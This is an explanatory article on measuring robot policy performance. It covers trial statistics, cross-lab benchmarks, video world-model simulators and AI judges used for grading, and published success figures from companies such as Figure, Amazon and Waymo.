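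For comparison, Jang considered a standard image recognition test with 150,000 pictures. At 10 milliseconds per picture, one machine can process them one at a time in 25 minutes, with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. His ten operators would need 50 days to run as many robot trials. Image generators take longer than 10 milliseconds per picture, but thousands of copies can run in parallel.

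Jang concluded in 2022 that roboticists already had enough data and that testing was the bottleneck. The gains from hundreds of thousands of hours of new recordings suggest that he was wrong about the data. But measuring those gains also required robot trials, and many of the comparisons used so few trials that they could detect only large improvements.

### Shared tests

Results from different laboratories are hard to compare because each has its own robot, table, lighting and tasks. In the tests described so far, π0.5's success rate ranged from 7.5% to about 97% (58 out of 60).

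In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and Lee (2025) proposed letting test conditions differ between laboratories. Evaluators at seven academic institutions used the same type of robot, but had no fixed list of tasks or scenes. They compared seven policies in more than 600 paired trials. The paper reports that this ranks policies more accurately than a conventional test at one site. Pairing helps because a dark room or slippery cup makes the task harder for both policies. But a ranking does not give a success rate, so the top-ranked policy may still fail most of the time.

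Later benchmarks go back to fixed tasks and report success rates. The real-robot half of *RoboDojo* (2026) tests ten policies on 18 tasks across three kinds of robot, with ten trials per task, or 180 trials per policy. Human experts with more than 1,500 hours of practice steered the same robots through the same tasks. Their results show what the hardware can do, which helps distinguish a policy's failures from the limits of the robot's arms and grippers. With 180 trials, a policy's overall success rate has a standard error of at most about 4 percentage points, but for a single task it can be about 16.

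Scores have been low on RoboChallenge, another public platform. *StarVLA-α* (April 2026) reports results on the platform's 11 tasks for one type of robot arm, which include inserting parts and turning objects around. The StarVLA-α policy succeeded in 33.6% of attempts and π0.5 in 12.7%. With credit for partial progress, they scored 54.5 and 27.6 out of 100.

Many laboratories can't afford to repeat each other's tests. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) addresses this with a real-robot benchmark designed to be cheap and easy to reproduce. Laboratories can spread the cost of testing by sharing the work, but every trial still takes up a real robot.

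### Grading robots inside a generated video

Video generators offer a way to avoid real trials. Engineers let a policy act inside a model that predicts what the robot's cameras would see, and count how often it succeeds there. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, did this at Google DeepMind with the video generator Veo 2:

1. They trained Veo 2 further on robot recordings, so that it takes a camera picture and a sequence of planned robot poses and generates the images that would follow.
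2. The policy receives an instruction and the first picture from each of the robot's four cameras, and produces one second of actions.
3. The generator shows the result in all four views, and the policy uses those images as its next observation.
4. After eight seconds, a person watches the clip and marks it as a success or a failure.

The team checked the method against more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot. In the main comparison, they tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, drawn from five tasks. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and its success rates rose and fell with the real ones but were lower.

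To measure errors in ranking, the team used the mean maximum rank violation. Let $R_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$, and let $v_{ij}$ be 1 if the simulator puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For $n$ policies,

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\, v_{ij}\,|R_i-R_j|.$$

Suppose three policies have real success rates of 70%, 60% and 30%, and the simulator gives them 40%, 45% and 10%. The simulator ranks the first two in the wrong order, and their real rates differ by 10 points, so the measure is $(0.1+0.1+0)/3\approx0.07$. A perfect ranking scores 0, and mistakes between nearly equal policies add little to the score.

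The researchers also edited images of the scenes to test which changes would make their best policy perform worse. The simulator predicted that stray toys on the table would reduce performance the least, a coloured cloth more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most. Real tests gave the same order, with a rank violation of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86, although the correlation is uncertain because it covers so few conditions. The clips also showed a possible reason for the failures. When told to move a pink brush, the policy headed for a more familiar object, a banana.

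This kind of test can reveal dangerous behaviour without putting anyone at risk. In one generated scene, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!", and the gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. The team then recreated both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way.

Contact is still a weak point for the simulator. Choromanski and colleagues report trouble with small objects, and in one clip a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. If such errors affect all the policies about equally, the simulator can still help engineers choose between a policy that succeeds 40% of the time and one that succeeds 60%. It cannot confirm that a policy succeeds 99.9% of the time, because if it shows the wrong outcome in just one run out of 50, its errors are 20 times as common as the robot's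 failures.

Other video models are wrong in the opposite direction. Ma and colleagues, from the Chinese company GigaAI and Tsinghua University, collected 324,000 generated segments from a competition with more than 100 teams. A complete attempt has 20 to 30 segments, so they collected roughly 11,000 to 16,000 attempts. People compared each attempt with the real robot's and scored it from 0 to 3, giving two points for the correct outcome and one for a convincing video.

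The models from the competition often overestimated success, because a clip could look plausible even when the robot's actions were poor. GigaWorld-1, the team's own model, came closer to the real success rates on the four tasks in that comparison, though the team still lists optimism about failures during contact as an unsolved problem. GigaWorld-1's headline improvement of 14.9% over Wan 2.2 is in the average of six measures of the video, including its aesthetic quality, and not in agreement with the real robot.

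Some video measures in the competition also predicted how useful a simulator was. Keeping objects recognisable from frame to frame had a correlation of 0.88 with the human scores, and correct perspective had a correlation of 0.86. A steady background had a correlation of −0.45, because a clip in which nothing moves has a perfectly steady background. Part of the link between good pictures and good scores comes from the scoring itself, since one of the three points is given for the look of the video.

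Drift makes long tasks harder to simulate. Over 40 seconds, the squared pixel error of Stable Video Diffusion grew about fivefold. Giving Wan 2.1 a memory of earlier frames reduced its squared error in the last eight seconds by roughly 60%.

Ma and colleagues also trained an AI judge to replace the people who score the clips. It gave the same score as people on 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos. This is far better than the untrained AI judges that rated physical plausibility in earlier tests, and good enough for comparing mediocre policies. But a judge that disagrees with people on one video in eight is of little use for testing a robot that fails once in a thousand attempts.

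### Robots at work

A video of a robot doing a task shows that it succeeded at least once. A test with a stated number of trials gives a success rate, and paid use suggests that someone finds the results worth the cost. Company announcements often don't distinguish between these kinds of evidence.

Figure released Helix 2.5 on 17 September 2026 and has published both a demonstration and a measurement of it. Adcock (2026), the company's founder, posted four hours of video from 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and called this kind of generalisation the "holy grail" of robotics. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) repeated the phrase and described the system as "allowing humanoids to generalise learned skills across unfamiliar homes and objects".

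According to 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a robot running Figure's Helix 2.5 model succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, in homes where Figure had collected no data. The evaluation was blind, and no test task made up more than 1.9% of the pretraining data. The standard error is about 2.4 points, or somewhat more if trials in the same home tend to succeed or fail together. A version with the same hardware and task data but no pretraining on Index, Figure's large dataset, succeeded 9% of the time, a difference far too large to be chance. Helix 2.5 also matched its predecessor's success rate with half as much task data, at a single site where the predecessor had trained.

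Amazon's record shows that an announcement can reveal little about a robot's performance. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay in October 2025 as a system that coordinates several robot arms in the company's warehouses. A note added to the page, dated 25 February 2026, says that Amazon no longer uses Blue Jay in its operations, although the underlying technology continues elsewhere. The note gives no reason, so Blue Jay may have been unreliable, too expensive or a poor fit. In December 2026, Amazon introduced FAR-1, a robot model with 62 billion parameters that Amazon says runs on about 500 production robots.

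| System | Where | Published figure | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gobano's towel folder | one laundry, 18-hour shift | 99.5% | successful folds |
| Sunday's Memo | 20 unfamiliar homes | 99.8% | working time without remote control |
| Figure's Helix 2.5 | 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% | successful trials |
| Amazon's FAR-1 | Amazon's operations | about 500 robots | extent of use |

The gap between Gobano's 99.5% and Figure's 56% comes partly from the tasks, since Figure's robot made beds and tidied rooms too. It also faced new rooms and objects in every home, while Gobano's robot folded white towels in one place.

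A large fleet also makes testing much cheaper. If 500 robots each make one attempt every 30 seconds, they complete 3,000 attempts in three minutes. Their operator can detect a fall in the success rate from 99.9% to 99.5% within the hour, provided someone or something records the failures. This works only for jobs the robots already do well enough for a company to use them, and mainly where mistakes are easy to fix, such as in a warehouse where a person can pick up a dropped parcel.

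Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, operates robots among the public on a large scale, carrying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. A car's job is to avoid contact with everything except the road. A car 2 metres wide in a lane about 3.7 metres wide has about 85 cm to spare on each side, more than 40 times the 2 cm margin with a towel. When the software is unsure, it can often slow down or stop, an option a robot doesn't have when a glass is slipping from its grip.

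Proving that a driverless car is safe still takes a great deal of driving. American roads have about 1.2 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. By the same calculation that gave 3,000 robot trials, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower. No company can repeat that for every software update, so companies have to rely on simulation and on more common events, such as minor collisions. Choromanski and colleagues note that simulators already help predict how self-driving software will perform on real roads, but that such methods are at an early stage for robots that handle objects.
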